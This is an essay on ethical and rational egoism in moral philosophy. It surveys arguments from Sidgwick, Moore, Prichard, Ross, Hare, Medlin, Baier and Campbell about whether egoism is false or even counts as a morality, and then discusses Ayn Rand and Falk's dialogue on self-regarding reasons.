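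He considered whether utilitarians could convert an egoist by argument. If the egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, they can point out that another person's equal happiness must be just as good. But a careful egoist will say only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Utilitarians then have no premise to argue from, and can only try to persuade him that helping others will make him happier.

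In the last chapter Sidgwick explains why he thinks the egoist can maintain his position. He writes that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". He concludes that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in an important sense in which they are not concerned with the quality of other people's. He does not see how anyone could prove that this distinction is not fundamental in deciding what it is ultimately rational for an individual to aim at.

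It is unclear what this passage establishes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses three readings. Sidgwick may only be noting that each person has separate memories and a separate history, which utilitarians accept without drawing an egoistic conclusion. He may be rejecting views such as Schopenhauer's, on which all selves are identical. Egoism does require separate persons, but their existence does not show that the separation matters to what one should do. Or he may mean that the individual's point of view, like the universe's, is not arbitrary. He then needs to explain why the points of view of a family or a country are arbitrary, as he believed. On any of these readings, the passage gives at most a reason to think that nobody has refuted egoism.

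Sidgwick also noticed a difficulty for egoism. If a utilitarian has to explain why I should sacrifice my happiness for someone else's, an egoist should have to explain why I should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. This is hard to explain if, as Hume thought, the self is only a series of connected feelings, since it is then unclear why one part of the series should be concerned about another. Sidgwick did not press the point, because people do not ordinarily think they need a reason to pursue their own interest. Derek Parfit later made it into a major argument against egoism.

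The two principles would not conflict if duty and self-interest always coincided. Sidgwick concluded that legal penalties, other people's opinion, and the pleasures and pains of conscience were together not enough to guarantee this. Sympathy was not enough either, because most people feel it strongly only for a few others. Sympathy for his wife and children may discourage a man from risking his life for strangers, even when that is his duty.

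Sidgwick called the result the "dualism of the practical reason". He found the rationality of self-regard as undeniable as that of self-sacrifice, and he ranked neither principle above the other, whereas Butler, who also had two principles, put conscience first. If God rewards those who promote the general happiness, the principles never conflict, but Sidgwick did not think ethics alone could prove that God exists or that the universe is just in some other way. Without such an assumption, he thought, we would have to admit a fundamental contradiction in our ideas of reasonable conduct. When the principles conflicted, practical reason would be "divided against itself", and nonrational impulses would decide what people did.

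Sidgwick usually describes the dualism of practical reason as a conflict between interest and duty. Frankena (1974), in *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, suggests that Sidgwick partly misconceived his own problem, which was really a possible conflict between two *ethical* principles that he regarded as self-evident. This reading seems to fit the structure of *The Methods of Ethics*, because the axiom of prudence appears in the same chapter as the axiom of benevolence and has the same kind of support. If Frankena is right, the egoist denies one ethical principle while following another.

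### Hayward on the word "ought"

Sidgwick died in 1900 believing that egoism had not been refuted. Within a generation, according to Shaver, hardly any philosopher defended it, and W. D. Ross described the view that we should seek only our own pleasure as out of date. Shaver mentions several possible causes besides philosophical argument. Fewer people believed in an afterlife that would reward virtue, which made the unattractive consequences of egoism more obvious, and the First World War may have made egoism unpopular. Philosophers may also have come to think that the only "ought" was the moral one, which would have removed egoism from ethics without anyone showing it was false.

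F. H. Hayward made an argument of that kind in 1901. He called "I ought to seek my own happiness" a "violent and gross case of abuse of language". He said that the egoist can only mean that he would like to have pleasure, which has nothing to do with morality, and that "ought" always implies some ideal of social and personal excellence. Hayward did not object to saying that I ought to seek my own *perfection*, perhaps because he thought that a perfect person would carry out duties to others.

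His only real argument was that "ought" implies an objective standard, whereas pleasure is as subjective as anything can be. Shaver calls this argument terrible. What gives people pleasure may vary from person to person, but if you and I disagree about whether people ought to pursue their own pleasure, at least one of us must be wrong, and "ought" requires no more objectivity than that. The argument would also rule out utilitarianism, which holds that we ought to promote pleasure in general.

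Hayward's appeal to usage is no better. Sidgwick had already held that prudential judgments express a "dictate of reason" just as moral ones do, and an egoist can say that by "ought" she means only what she has most reason to do. If Hayward had been right about "ought", he would have shown that egoism was not a morality and that egoists needed another word, but not that anyone had a reason to act differently.

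### Moore's contradiction

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore tried to show that egoism contradicts itself. Shaver sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The egoist holds that I ought to maximize my own good.
2. He also holds that other people ought not to maximize my good, since they should maximize theirs.
3. To call something "my good" is to say that it is good that I have it.
4. If it is good that I have something, then other people ought to maximize my having it.

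Steps 3 and 4 imply that other people ought to maximize my good, which step 2 denies.

An egoist can avoid the argument by not using the phrase "my good". Sidgwick's egoist usually says that each person ought to pursue his own happiness, which implies nothing about what others ought to do for him. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher who rejected egoism, made this reply on the egoist's behalf. Later philosophers kept the phrase but denied step 3, treating what is good for me as a separate notion that gives reasons only to me.

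C. D. Broad attacked step 4 by pointing out that an egoist can agree that equally pleasant experiences are equally good no matter who has them. But the egoist adds that, of the good things in the world, each person is properly concerned only with his own states of mind. If I sacrifice myself to produce a greater good for you, the egoist will say my act is unfitting, and therefore wrong, however good its results. The egoist thus rejects Moore's assumption that the right act is always the one with the best results.

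Many of Moore's contemporaries also rejected his assumption. Prichard and Ross thought that a person ought to keep a promise even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, and Prichard thought that a person might be right to help his father even when he could do more good for a stranger. They could not use Moore's argument against egoists without giving up their own views. Bertrand Russell, who did accept Moore's assumption, compared the egoist to a man who on Sundays thinks only of his welfare on future Sundays. The comparison counts against egoism only if it makes no difference who enjoys a good, which is the point in dispute.

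Even if Moore's argument had been sound, it would have shown only that egoism could not be true. Egoism could still have been a morality, since moral doctrines can turn out to be inconsistent. If rejecting Moore's assumption were enough to put someone outside morality, Prichard and Ross would be outside it too.

### Prichard and Ross on duty

Prichard's own objection was that advantage has nothing to do with duty. He asks us to imagine that we are unwilling to get up early and then remember that we would gain something substantial by doing so. The thought may make us less unwilling, but it will not make us think that we have a duty to get up. Prichard concludes that whether an act benefits us is "simply irrelevant" to whether we have a duty to do it. In one place he says that a theory basing duty on the agent's happiness turns the moral "ought" into a nonmoral one, and so is strictly not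 a theory of duty.

Ross agreed. He wrote in 1930 that egoism fails because a great part of duty obviously consists in respecting other people's rights and furthering their interests, whatever the consequences for ourselves. Plato may be right that nobody loses by this in the long run, but Ross considered that irrelevant to whether such acts are right.

Part of this repeats Kant's contrast, and Sidgwick's answer still applies. Prichard tends to slide from what benefits a person to what that person wants. But an egoist can say that I ought to get up whatever I want at the moment, because I will be better off, and this is a categorical demand. Prichard also appeals to our "sense of obligation", which he thinks is never produced by proving that an act benefits us. Shaver asks why that sense arises when it does. If it depends on a belief that we must do the act regardless of our desires, this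 appeal repeats the earlier argument.

Prichard is more convincing if "duty" means moral duty. Few people would say they had a moral duty to take a profitable job, but the profit is still a reason to take it. The egoist can therefore accept what Prichard and Ross say about duty and claim only to describe what people have most reason to do.

Unlike Moore, Prichard and Ross gave a reason to deny that egoism is a moral theory, though its strength depends on their conception of duty. It will persuade people who already hold the social conception of morality, but those who hold the Socratic conception will reply that the alcoholic ought to stop drinking for his own sake, and that this is a moral "ought". Prichard's example of getting up early does not settle the disagreement, because the two sides will describe it differently.

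Both men also made a separate claim, which Shaver thinks is much stronger, that self-interest is not the *only* thing that makes acts right. An act may be right because it keeps a promise or looks after my parents. One can believe this and still think that self-interest counts.

### Ewing's objection

A. C. Ewing, whose *Ethics* appeared in 1953, accepted that the fact that an act will make me happy is a good reason for doing it, whether or not it creates a moral obligation. He thought this explained the appeal of egoism. Philosophers like to bring everything under one principle, and when they find one that obviously supplies some reasons, they are tempted to think it supplies them all. But even if hurting other people never increased my own pleasure, he argued, that would not be the main reason why hurting them was wrong. He thought the wrongness of needlessly and intentionally hurting someone,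 whether or not it also hurts me, was as clear as the goodness of my own pleasure.

Shaver states the objection in two parts, which he labels O1 and O2:

- **O1:** There are reasons for acting other than the fact that an act will maximize my self-interest. That the act would give pleasure to others is one, and that it would keep a promise is another.
- **O2:** Sometimes what makes an act right is a fact of this other kind, and not that the act maximizes my self-interest.

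Anyone who accepts O2 has to accept O1, since a fact that makes an act right must be a reason for doing it. Someone could accept O1 and reject O2 by holding that there are many kinds of reasons but that self-interested reasons are always decisive. Sidgwick can certainly accept O1, because he believed in reasons of both kinds, and the objection is aimed at people who recognize only one kind.

"Reason" and "right" here have the plain sense and not a specifically moral one, so the egoist cannot escape as she did from Prichard, by giving up the word "duty". Nor will it help her to show that honesty and kindness always pay. Ewing did also argue that egoism gives wrong verdicts, for example by approving of a dying man's revenge if it makes his last hours happier. But O1 and O2 concern the grounds of our judgments, and they would apply to an egoist who recommended exactly what everyone else does.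 Ewing extended the objection to egoists who count virtue as part of their own interest, remarking that a man who decided everything by its effect on his own character would be a prig rather than a saint. (Whether this touches Plato and Aristotle depends on how one reads them.)

An egoist may object that this begs the question, since she denies that there are any such reasons. Shaver replies that egoists traditionally offered to vindicate our ordinary moral beliefs by showing that acting on them is in our interest. Those beliefs include beliefs about why we should act, such as that I should keep a promise because I made it, and an egoist who rejects them has not vindicated them. An egoist who does not want to vindicate ordinary moral beliefs has to show that nearly everyone is wrong to think that another person's need is a reason to help. Perhaps she could do this by explaining the belief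 away as a product of religion or evolution. Ewing admitted that he could not refute someone who doubted all ordinary moral judgments, and could only prevent that person from refuting him.

Alison Hills raises another difficulty. Utilitarians and Kantians both believe that we have reason to help people in need, but they explain it so differently that their agreement may be superficial. She suggests that one should suspend judgment when there is so much disagreement. Shaver answers that they agree on a good deal, including that the death of the person in need would be bad and that this is part of why one should help. I think this reply is adequate, because two people can be sure that a bridge is unsafe while disagreeing about which part will fail.

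If O1 is true, rational egoism is false, because rational egoists say that self-interest is the only ultimate source of reasons. But egoism could still be a morality. In his objection, Ewing treats the egoist as someone who has tried to say what makes acts right but has left out most of the answer. Prichard, Ross and E. F. Carritt objected similarly to the ideal utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good and who count such things as knowledge as good in themselves. They said that these utilitarians were wrong about *why* one should keep a promise, but did not deny that the utilitarians had a moral theory.

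That comparison also raises a doubt about Shaver's history, since ideal utilitarianism survived the charge and egoism did not. He suggests that ideal utilitarians had a better reply. They could say that a broken promise is bad in itself, which is close to what most people believe, while egoists had to say that it is bad because it harms the person who breaks it. He concedes that the objection's influence is hard to prove, because few later writers gave it as their reason for ignoring egoism. Frankena did, writing in his textbook *Ethics* (1963) that it is hard to believe there are no moral obligations independent of our own welfare. But his discussion of egoism there dealt mainly with whether it qualifies as a moral theory and with psychological egoism, the only basis for it that he considered.

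## Tests meant to show that egoism is not a morality, 1957 to 1973

Frankena's textbook appeared in the middle of a long argument about what a set of principles must be like to count as a morality. Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, recalls that philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s made many attempts to show that ethical egoism was inconsistent or incoherent, and believes the consensus has long been that they all failed. Some wanted to show that egoism was false and others that it was not a moral theory, but they often used the same arguments. Since even an incoherent doctrine can be someone's morality, it helps to ask of each proposed test why anyone would think a morality must pass it.

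### Prescriptivity and universalizability

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptive and universalizable. Anyone who sincerely accepts the prescriptive judgment "I ought to pay" also accepts "Let me pay". Hare thought moral judgments must be prescriptive because otherwise they would be irrelevant to choosing what to do. Egoism easily meets this requirement, because it tells people what to do. The requirement also seems fair, since egoists want to guide conduct as much as anyone else does.

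A judgment is universalizable if whoever makes it must make the same judgment about any relevantly similar case. In *Hare on Universalizability*, LeMasters explains that Hare based this requirement on the descriptive meaning of moral words. An act is good because of its other features, so it makes no sense to call one act good but deny that an exactly similar act is good. Someone who judges two apparently similar cases differently must either accept that some principle distinguishes them or admit that he is not making moral judgments.

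Egoism also passes the universalizability test, as Sidgwick had recognized. But Bloomfield points out that the free-riding egoist fails it, and concludes that the test is less neutral than it looks.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare combined the two requirements into a harder test. Suppose A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B is inclined to say that he ought to imprison A. If he says so, he must accept that anyone in his position ought to do the same, and therefore that C ought to imprison him. Because "ought" is prescriptive, he must also accept "Let C put me into prison". He cannot sincerely accept this, so he has to give up his judgment about A.

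If B is an egoist, he will say that he ought to imprison A because doing so would benefit B. He can readily agree that C ought to imprison him if that would benefit C, but he has difficulty with Hare's next step, which requires him to accept "Let C put me into prison". Hare allowed that a "fanatic", someone so devoted to a principle that he does not mind suffering for it, might accept this. An egoist could hardly be a fanatic of this kind, since that would mean putting a principle ahead of his own interests.

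The egoist's best reply is to deny that he has to want C to do what C ought to do. Hare would say that the egoist is then no longer using "ought" prescriptively. But Hare also wrote that selfish, prudential reasoning becomes moral reasoning when B gives A's interests and inclinations the weight he would give his own. If the test includes this requirement, it already contains the regard for others that the egoist rejects. Hare later tried to derive utilitarianism from prescriptivity and universalizability. As Bloomfield remarks, the derivation could have succeeded only if those two requirements were already not neutral.

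Alasdair MacIntyre had already objected to universalizability in "What Morality Is Not" (1957). He used Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student might decide to go while allowing that someone else in his situation could stay without blame. MacIntyre also described a pacifist who says that he ought not to fight but that he cannot condemn responsible people who do. The pacifist may have moral grounds for refusing to legislate for others, yet Hare would have to say that he has not made a moral judgment. MacIntyre thought that Hare had built into the meaning of "morality" the liberal principle that everyone should be judged by the same standard.

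Don Locke replied in 1968 that Sartre's student could think it wrong for another student to stay at home and still not blame him. LeMasters adds that MacIntyre never attacks Hare's premise that an act's moral qualities depend on its other features. Frankena (1958), in *MacIntyre On Defining Morality*, observed that one of MacIntyre's arguments, if it worked, would count against every definition of "morality", not only Hare's. These replies seem to me to answer the student example better than the example of the pacifist, who declines to judge other people at all.

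Locke himself worried that the test might exclude nobody. A man called Nimrod Q. Poindexter could say that he ought to rule because all persons named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule, and this principle is universal in form. Hare would presumably answer that a name is not a morally relevant difference, but Locke replied that this brings a moral judgment into a test that was supposed to be purely logical. If he is right, even a free rider could pass the test by describing himself in enough detail.

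### Consistent advice

Brian Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism" (1957) is the best-known attempt to show that an egoist cannot consistently address his doctrine to everyone. Hauptli (2013) sets out the argument in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*. Medlin first sets aside two positions that he does not regard as ethical egoism. The first is held by someone who simply intends to look after himself, or who thinks that everybody should look after him. Medlin says that such indifference to morals "may be wicked, but it is not a perverse morality". The second is the view that people should pursue their own interests because everyone will be happier if they do, which is utilitarianism combined with a doubtful theory of economics or psychology. This leaves the view that everyone ought to pursue their own interests, and that this is an ultimate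 principle.

Medlin believed that people assert ultimate principles to express their own wants and to produce similar wants in others, not to state facts. On this view, when Brian says that everyone ought to look after himself, he expresses a want for Brian to come out on top and a lack of concern for Tom, Dick and Harry. But he also expresses a want for Tom to come out on top and a lack of concern for Brian, Dick and Harry, and so on for each person. These attitudes are incompatible. Medlin admitted that people often have incompatible attitudes, and he did not call the egoist's principle contradictory. He objected that a principle expressing such attitudes cannot tell anybody what to do.

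John Hospers answered in 1961 that the egoist can hope that everyone *tries* to win, as a spectator does at a game, without hoping that everyone wins. Perhaps the egoist enjoys danger and would like to live among ruthless competitors who neither give nor expect help. This attitude is consistent, but Hospers acknowledged that it waters egoism down. It also suits only egoists with unusual tastes, since most people would rather their rivals did not try very hard.

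Jesse Kalin's reply, in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970), applies to egoists of every temperament. He denied that believing someone ought to do something involves wanting them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a competitive game, in which I can think my opponent would be wise to adopt a certain strategy and also hope she does not think of it.

The encyclopedia applies this to a hockey game with one seat left. Suppose that Ann and Bob are egoists and that either would benefit from going. According to ethical egoism, Ann ought to go and Bob ought to go, although they cannot both have the seat. Egoism recommends to Ann that she go and to Bob that he go. It does not recommend to anyone that both go, so it does not recommend something impossible, though it may seem to. Nor does it rank the possible outcomes from a standpoint outside both of them.

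Ann can therefore *state*, without contradicting herself, the principle that each person ought to take the seat if doing so serves their interests. She will not *want* everyone to follow it, because she would like Bob to stay at home. She also has good reason not to *teach* it to him. If Bob believes that he ought to let other people go first, she will do better to encourage that belief. Medlin's argument conflates stating the principle with wanting everyone to follow it. That might be legitimate if moral judgments only expressed wants, but the egoist can reject this theory, as many philosophers with no sympathy for egoism do. If Ann were already in her seat, or wanted to buy something that Bob was selling, she might be quite happy for him to pursue his own interests, and even to tell him so.

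### Settling conflicts of interest

Kurt Baier thought that morality exists for cases like the last seat. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), he argued that when interests conflict, we look for a "higher" point of view from which to settle the conflict. Consistent egoists have no such point of view, because they make each person's private interest the highest court of appeal. Baier concluded that the point of view of self-interest cannot be the moral one, because "the moral point of view" *means* a court of appeal for conflicts of interest.

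Egoism clearly fails this test, because Baier demands a neutral ranking of outcomes, and the reply that saved Ann from inconsistency was that egoism provides none. It is less clear that ordinary morality passes. Most people would say that Ann and Bob may both try to get the seat, as long as neither trips the other on the stairs. If the last seat were in a lifeboat, and each of them had a child to save, many people would say that each ought to try to save their own child. Ordinary morality would then give them conflicting aims, just as egoism does. A defender of Baier can say that ordinary morality still limits how they may pursue those aims, whereas egoism limits them only by what is prudent. That is true, but it is weaker than the claim that morality must settle every conflict.

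Baier's premise about what we mean by "the moral point of view" also assumes the social conception of morality. Someone who sees morality as an answer to the question of how to live will agree that it must cover conflicts with other people, but not that this is its purpose.

Baier had a further argument, which relied on the principle that if someone morally ought to do something, it is wrong for anyone else to prevent it. Egoism violates this principle whenever Ann would gain by hiding Bob's ticket. Richmond Campbell's "A Short Refutation of Ethical Egoism" (1972), which Tilley considers the most challenging of the attempted refutations, starts from the same kind of case:

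1. There can be a situation in which a certain act is best for M's self-interest, and preventing M from doing it is best for N's.
2. If ethical egoism is true, M morally ought to do the act and N morally ought to prevent it.
3. If M ought to do it and N ought to prevent it, then it is logically possible that M does it and N prevents it.
4. That is not logically possible.
5. So ethical egoism is not true.

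Tilley rejects step 3 and offers a counterexample that does not depend on egoism. If Mel climbs a mountain, his mother will give two million dollars to charity. If Nell prevents the climb, which she could do by taking some equipment from his backpack, Mel's father will give thirty million. Mel knows that Nell will not interfere. He therefore ought to climb, since his mother's donation is the only one he can bring about; his father will not donate if Mel simply stays home. Nell nevertheless ought to stop him, since she can easily bring about a much larger donation. A utilitarian can accept both judgments, and Tilley argues that followers of most other moral theories can too. If Campbell's argument were sound, a version of it with "general happiness" in place of "self-interest" would refute utilitarianism.

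The example also counts against Baier's principle, since Nell ought to prevent something that Mel ought to do. By 1973, Baier had replaced the principle with another, that one should never *aim* at preventing someone from doing as he ought. This does not seem to help, because Nell interferes only as a means to the donation, and Ann hides the ticket only as a means to seeing the game. The new principle forbids both actions if aiming at something includes choosing it as a means, and neither if it does not.

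A more modest principle is that if Bob ought to do something, others have at least some reason to let him do it. Tilley's example is compatible with this principle, because he allows that there may be something wrong with stopping Mel even though Nell ought to do it. Egoism violates the principle, since the fact that Bob ought to go gives Ann no reason to leave his ticket alone. But an egoist will reject the principle, as she rejects the rest of ordinary morality, because it gives her a reason to act that has nothing to do with her own interests.

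### Publicity

Medlin also argued that an egoist defeats his own purposes by preaching egoism. If he convinces his audience, they will seize their own advantage at his expense, so he ought to persuade them of something else. The egoist might reply that he enjoys preaching enough to accept this harm, but Medlin thought little of a doctrine that one can announce only in special circumstances.

This shows only that egoists often have reason to keep quiet. It becomes an argument that egoism is not a morality only if we add that a morality must be something people can share. In a 1954 article, Baier had required that moral rules be teachable to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an ethical egoist is unlikely to blame other people for violating egoism, to justify her conduct to them by it, or to express resentment or forgiveness. If Bob neglects his own interests and lets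 Ann have the seat, she will be delighted, even though he has done wrong by her theory. If he pushes past her and takes it, she will be furious but cannot accuse him of doing wrong.

I find the publicity test the most impressive of the tests. People do use morality to hold one another to account, and a moral code that its followers never use in this way is at least a strange one. Unlike the demand for a neutral standpoint, the test leaves open whose interests the code should serve. Kalin (1975) partly accepted it in *Two Kinds of Moral Reasoning*. He described morality, in what he called a technical sense, as a set of activities between people that includes praising, blaming, advising, punishing, excusing and justifying, and allowed that egoism is not "moral" in that sense. But he still defended egoism as an ethical theory about what a person ought to do, all things considered.

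The test could also exclude other theories, such as utilitarianism. Suppose that people would be less happy if they all believed in utilitarianism, perhaps because they would calculate badly and stop trusting one another's promises. Utilitarians would then have to keep their theory to themselves, but few philosophers would say that it had stopped being a moral theory. One might reply that utilitarians would be keeping quiet for everyone's benefit, while Ann keeps quiet to take advantage of Bob. That difference is real, but it lies in the purpose of the secrecy, so anyone who appeals to it has gone back to testing whose interests the theory serves.

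A theory that nobody can recommend may be a poor candidate for a public moral code. But to conclude that a person who silently lives by it has no morality, we would have to assume already that a morality is essentially something shared.

### Uncompensated sacrifice

Some philosophers hold that a moral theory must sometimes require people to accept a loss without compensation. The idea is plausible because many familiar duties require this, including the duty to save a drowning stranger even if it means getting a shirtsleeve wet. Ordinary morality also ranks duties at least partly by how much they help other people. But I might gain more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief, and egoism would then make helping the opera society the more important duty.

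Ethical egoism fails this test by definition. An egoist might reply that she can get the full benefits of cooperation only if she really gives weight to other people, so she should convert to some other morality for selfish reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that converting is worthwhile. People will usually cooperate with someone who acts as if others counted, whatever her motives, and a real convert may have to make a sacrifice that is not in her interest overall. Even if she converts, the morality that passes the test is her new one.

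Using the sacrifice test to show that egoism is not a moral theory assumes nearly everything in dispute, because egoism is the denial that we ought to make such sacrifices. The test may also exclude too much. Paley taught that God repays every good act, and Socrates argued in the *Republic* that the just person is always happier. On either view, people who do right are always repaid for their losses. One could revise the test to require that a theory tell us to help others even if, contrary to fact, we would get nothing for it. Paley's theory would probably still fail, and it is hard to say whether Plato's would.

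### Ayn Rand's code

The egoists in these arguments are mostly invented. Khawaja (2000), in *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, complains that the critics prefer imaginary egoists to real ones and usually distort Ayn Rand's views when they mention her. Rand (1905–1982) was a Russian-American novelist whose *Atlas Shrugged* came out in the same year as Medlin's article. Its hero tells his listeners that they "have heard no concepts of morality but the mystical or the social", meaning that they think morality serves either God or their neighbors, and never their own lives. He says that their own happiness is the only moral purpose of their lives.

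Rand thought that ethics should begin by asking why people need a code of values. Her answer, as Khawaja explains it, was that living things have to act to stay alive. Other organisms do so more or less automatically, but human beings have to discover what their lives require and choose to pursue it, so they need principles that will last a lifetime. Her standard of value was the survival of a rational being over a whole life. From this she derived three main values (reason, purpose and self-esteem), three corresponding virtues (rationality, productiveness and pride), and further virtues such as honesty, integrity, independence and justice. Aaron Smith (2019), in *Can Selfishness Be a Moral Ideal?*, writes that for Rand morality is not essentially about a person's relation to others, though it has to define that relation. She held that people may deal with one another by persuasion and trade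 but not by force or fraud.

Rand's code is prescriptive, although its demands apply only to those who have chosen to live, which a Kantian would count against it. It is universalizable, because it applies to every human being for the same reasons. Rand wanted everyone to follow it and spent decades teaching it in novels, essays and lectures, so she also passes the tests that Medlin's egoist fails. She could do this because she denied that the interests of rational people conflict. As Khawaja presents her view, virtue is part of each person's interest, and each of us gains from other people's virtues and not from their weaknesses. Baier and others simply assume that egoism leads to conflicts of interest. James Rachels said that an egoist would have no reason not to burn down a building full of people for the thrill of it. Khawaja similarly replies that nobody has explained how arson would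 promote anyone's life as Rand describes it.

The last hockey seat is a harder case, because Ann and Bob may both be honest, productive people who would enjoy the game. A follower of Rand can say that neither has an interest in getting a seat by cheating, and that both benefit from living where people buy seats fairly. But it is still better for Ann if Bob's bus is late. If she could secretly delay it, the follower of Rand has to say that she would always lose more in virtue than she gained in enjoyment. Khawaja argues that a person needs virtue throughout life, so an isolated act of vice is never in her interest. A critic will ask why one undetected exception should do so much damage. If the answer is that respecting other people's rights is part of one's interest, Rand has removed the conflict by putting the ordinary limits on selfishness into her definition of self-interest.

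Critics also say that Rand defends egoism by attacking an extreme alternative. *Introduction to Philosophy* (2011), a university course handout, lays out Rachels's version of her argument. On this version, each person has only one life, which should be of supreme importance to them. Altruism demands that they always put other people's interests first, whereas egoism lets them give their own interests ultimate value, so they should accept egoism. This argument overlooks moralities that give weight to both, including ordinary morality, which asks people to make a small sacrifice, such as a shirtsleeve, but not to give up their lives. Rachels also charged that egoism is arbitrary in the way racism is, because it favors one person over others without showing any relevant difference between them. These are objections to the truth of Rand's view or to her argument for it, not to its being a morality.

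Rand fails only the sacrifice test, and she does so deliberately, because she rejected the idea that morality requires sacrifice. She had an account of the good life, a list of virtues and a view about what people owe one another, so to deny on this ground alone that she had a moral theory would be to make the mistake she complained of. But her success on the other tests depends on her claim that rational interests never conflict. An egoist who rejects that claim is in the same position as Ann, who hopes that Bob misses his bus.

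### The retreat to rational egoism

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on egoism, Robert Shaver notes that an ethical egoist could dispute each of these tests. But he thinks it neater to defend rational egoism instead, because conditions on moral theories do not apply to it. He thinks this captures what ethical egoists intend anyway, since hardly any of them believe both that egoism is the correct morality and that they have most reason to act against it.

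An egoist who retreats in this way can still say that a man who ruins himself for strangers has acted against reason, but she can no longer say that he has done moral wrong. She also has no account of moral right and wrong to rival the utilitarian's. Rand could not have made this retreat without abandoning her main purpose, to show that people who live for themselves are morally good.

Rational egoism also has a non-moral competitor, the instrumental theory of rationality, according to which I ought to do whatever best satisfies my preferences, whatever they are. If I care more about my friends' lives than my own, it may be rational for me to die for them. The rational egoist has to deny this, and Shaver thinks the instrumental theory better fits our most confident judgments about rational action.

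Shaver mentions an argument that leads from rational egoism back to ethical egoism. If rational egoism is true, and if the best moral theory must tell me what I have most reason to do, then the best moral theory is egoism. He calls the second premise plausible. A philosopher who begins from the question of how to live will probably accept it at once. But one who thinks morality is about how we treat other people can reply that a moral theory tells me what I owe them, and that whether I have most reason to do it is a separate question.

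## Falk and Frankena on two meanings of "morality", 1963 to 1966

W. D. Falk's "Morality, Self, and Others" (1963) helps to decide whether an egoist who gives up the word "moral" and keeps only the plain "ought" has lost something important or only changed her vocabulary. The paper, which Bloomfield reprinted in his 2008 collection, opens with a dialogue between two characters, In and Out, who disagree about whether a person's own good can supply moral reasons.

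### The dialogue

In believes that he had a moral education. As a child he learned to share his sweets, keep clean and not mistreat other children. Later he learned to keep his word, work, save, stay off drink and not waste the best years of his life. He came to see that he ought to do these things on their merits, whether or not anybody told him to. Out asks what the merits were. In's tutor, an admirer of Aristotle, had explained that unsociable people are not treated sociably in return, that dirt breeds disease and that drink leaves a man a wreck. Out replies that In never even began a moral education, because a moral duty is one that a person has for the sake of other people or the general good. Out thinks the tutor should have told In to keep clean to please other people.

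In admits that his upbringing was too narrow and agrees that other people's good is a reason too. This does not satisfy Out, who holds that self-regarding reasons are not moral reasons at all. In finds that artificial, since people ordinarily give mixed reasons. They say that one ought not to lie because honesty is a good social rule and because a habit of evasion damages the liar. In also worries that people will not bother to look after themselves if they hear they have no moral commitment to do so.

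In then appeals to the Greeks. For Plato, a moral being was a person who lived rightly, kept himself sane and self-possessed, and did whatever good and sufficient reasons directed him to do. Temperance was as much a part of this as paying debts. Out answers that the example only shows how distant the Greek concept is from ours. In thinks the distance is smaller. We call an improvident man morally weak, we say it takes moral courage to stick to a vocation in adversity, and we credit a man with moral strength for resisting drink in company for the sake of his health. These phrases show that looking after oneself may take moral strength, but they don't show that one's own good is a moral aim, because they describe a power of self-control that people can use for many purposes.

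Out's next example is a desert island with no other person or animal on it. He thinks it inconceivable that a man there could have moral duties. Out adds that if the castaway did have a moral duty to do what was good for himself, it might be his moral duty to let another shipwrecked man starve when he arrived to share the castaway's vegetables. In does not respond to this example directly. He says that other people's good need not always come first, and that it may be sound moral advice to tell a good-hearted, weak-willed person to stop neglecting his own future, even if this hurts others.

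Finally, Out observes that we blame people who are negligent about providing dentures for others, but merely call people unwise if they are slack about brushing their own teeth. In agrees, and explains that someone who neglects only himself is no threat to his neighbors, so his failing is no concern of theirs. In adds that he still has reason to reproach *himself* if he has evaded something he was convinced he ought to do.

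### What a rule of language can settle

At this point In agrees to call an "ought" moral only if its grounds concern other people. But he observes that we expect a moral "ought" both to rest on regard for others and to bind us seriously, leaving no reasonable option to act otherwise. A personal "ought" may still bind us in this way, even though it cannot have the social grounds.

Out refuses the concession on these terms, because he meant that personal reasons are inferior guides to action, not just that they need another name. In answers with the example of a lay analyst, a psychoanalyst who has no medical degree. If only people with medical degrees are doctors, no lay analyst is a doctor, but it does not follow that lay analysts cannot cure anyone. Likewise, a rule of language about which reasons we call "moral" does not settle which reasons bind us.

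Personal reasons also would not become more binding if everyone agreed to call them moral. An egoist therefore has the same reasons whether she calls them moral or retreats to the plain "ought".

### Courage on one's own behalf

Falk spends the rest of the essay asking whether personal reasons deserve their low reputation. Critics usually dismiss them as "only" prudence, but Falk replies that prudence, or playing safe, is just one way of looking after oneself. Insuring a house is prudent, while undergoing a dangerous operation as a long shot at recovering one's health is not, although it may be the best thing a person can do for himself. Explorers, artists and mountaineers may also serve themselves better by taking great risks. They need courage, which people more readily count as a virtue. Falk says that "the price of virtue varies with the market", and he suspects that we think little of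 prudence because it comes easily in a society used to insurance. It was scarcer in Butler's time.

He also imagines people who, for their own benefit, are peaceable and honest on principle, even when honesty does not pay. They reason that this is their best hope, however slim, of helping to make a society fit for them to live in. Falk says that asking whether such people have moral virtue is like asking whether a ski is an article of footwear. "Not quite" is a fair answer, and "not at all" would be more misleading. A rational egoist who judges each act by what she gains from it could not live like this, since she ought to cheat whenever cheating pays, but an egoist who judges rules or character traits by that test perhaps could.

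Another objection to personal reasons is that they yield only what Kant called hypothetical imperatives, so I have no need to save for my future if I stop caring about it. Falk replies that most people already seek their own good, so we seldom tell them they ought to. Nobody tells a healthy man that he ought to eat his breakfast, though one might tell a convalescent this. When people stop caring about themselves, he argues, their own good becomes something they ought to pursue whatever they happen to want.

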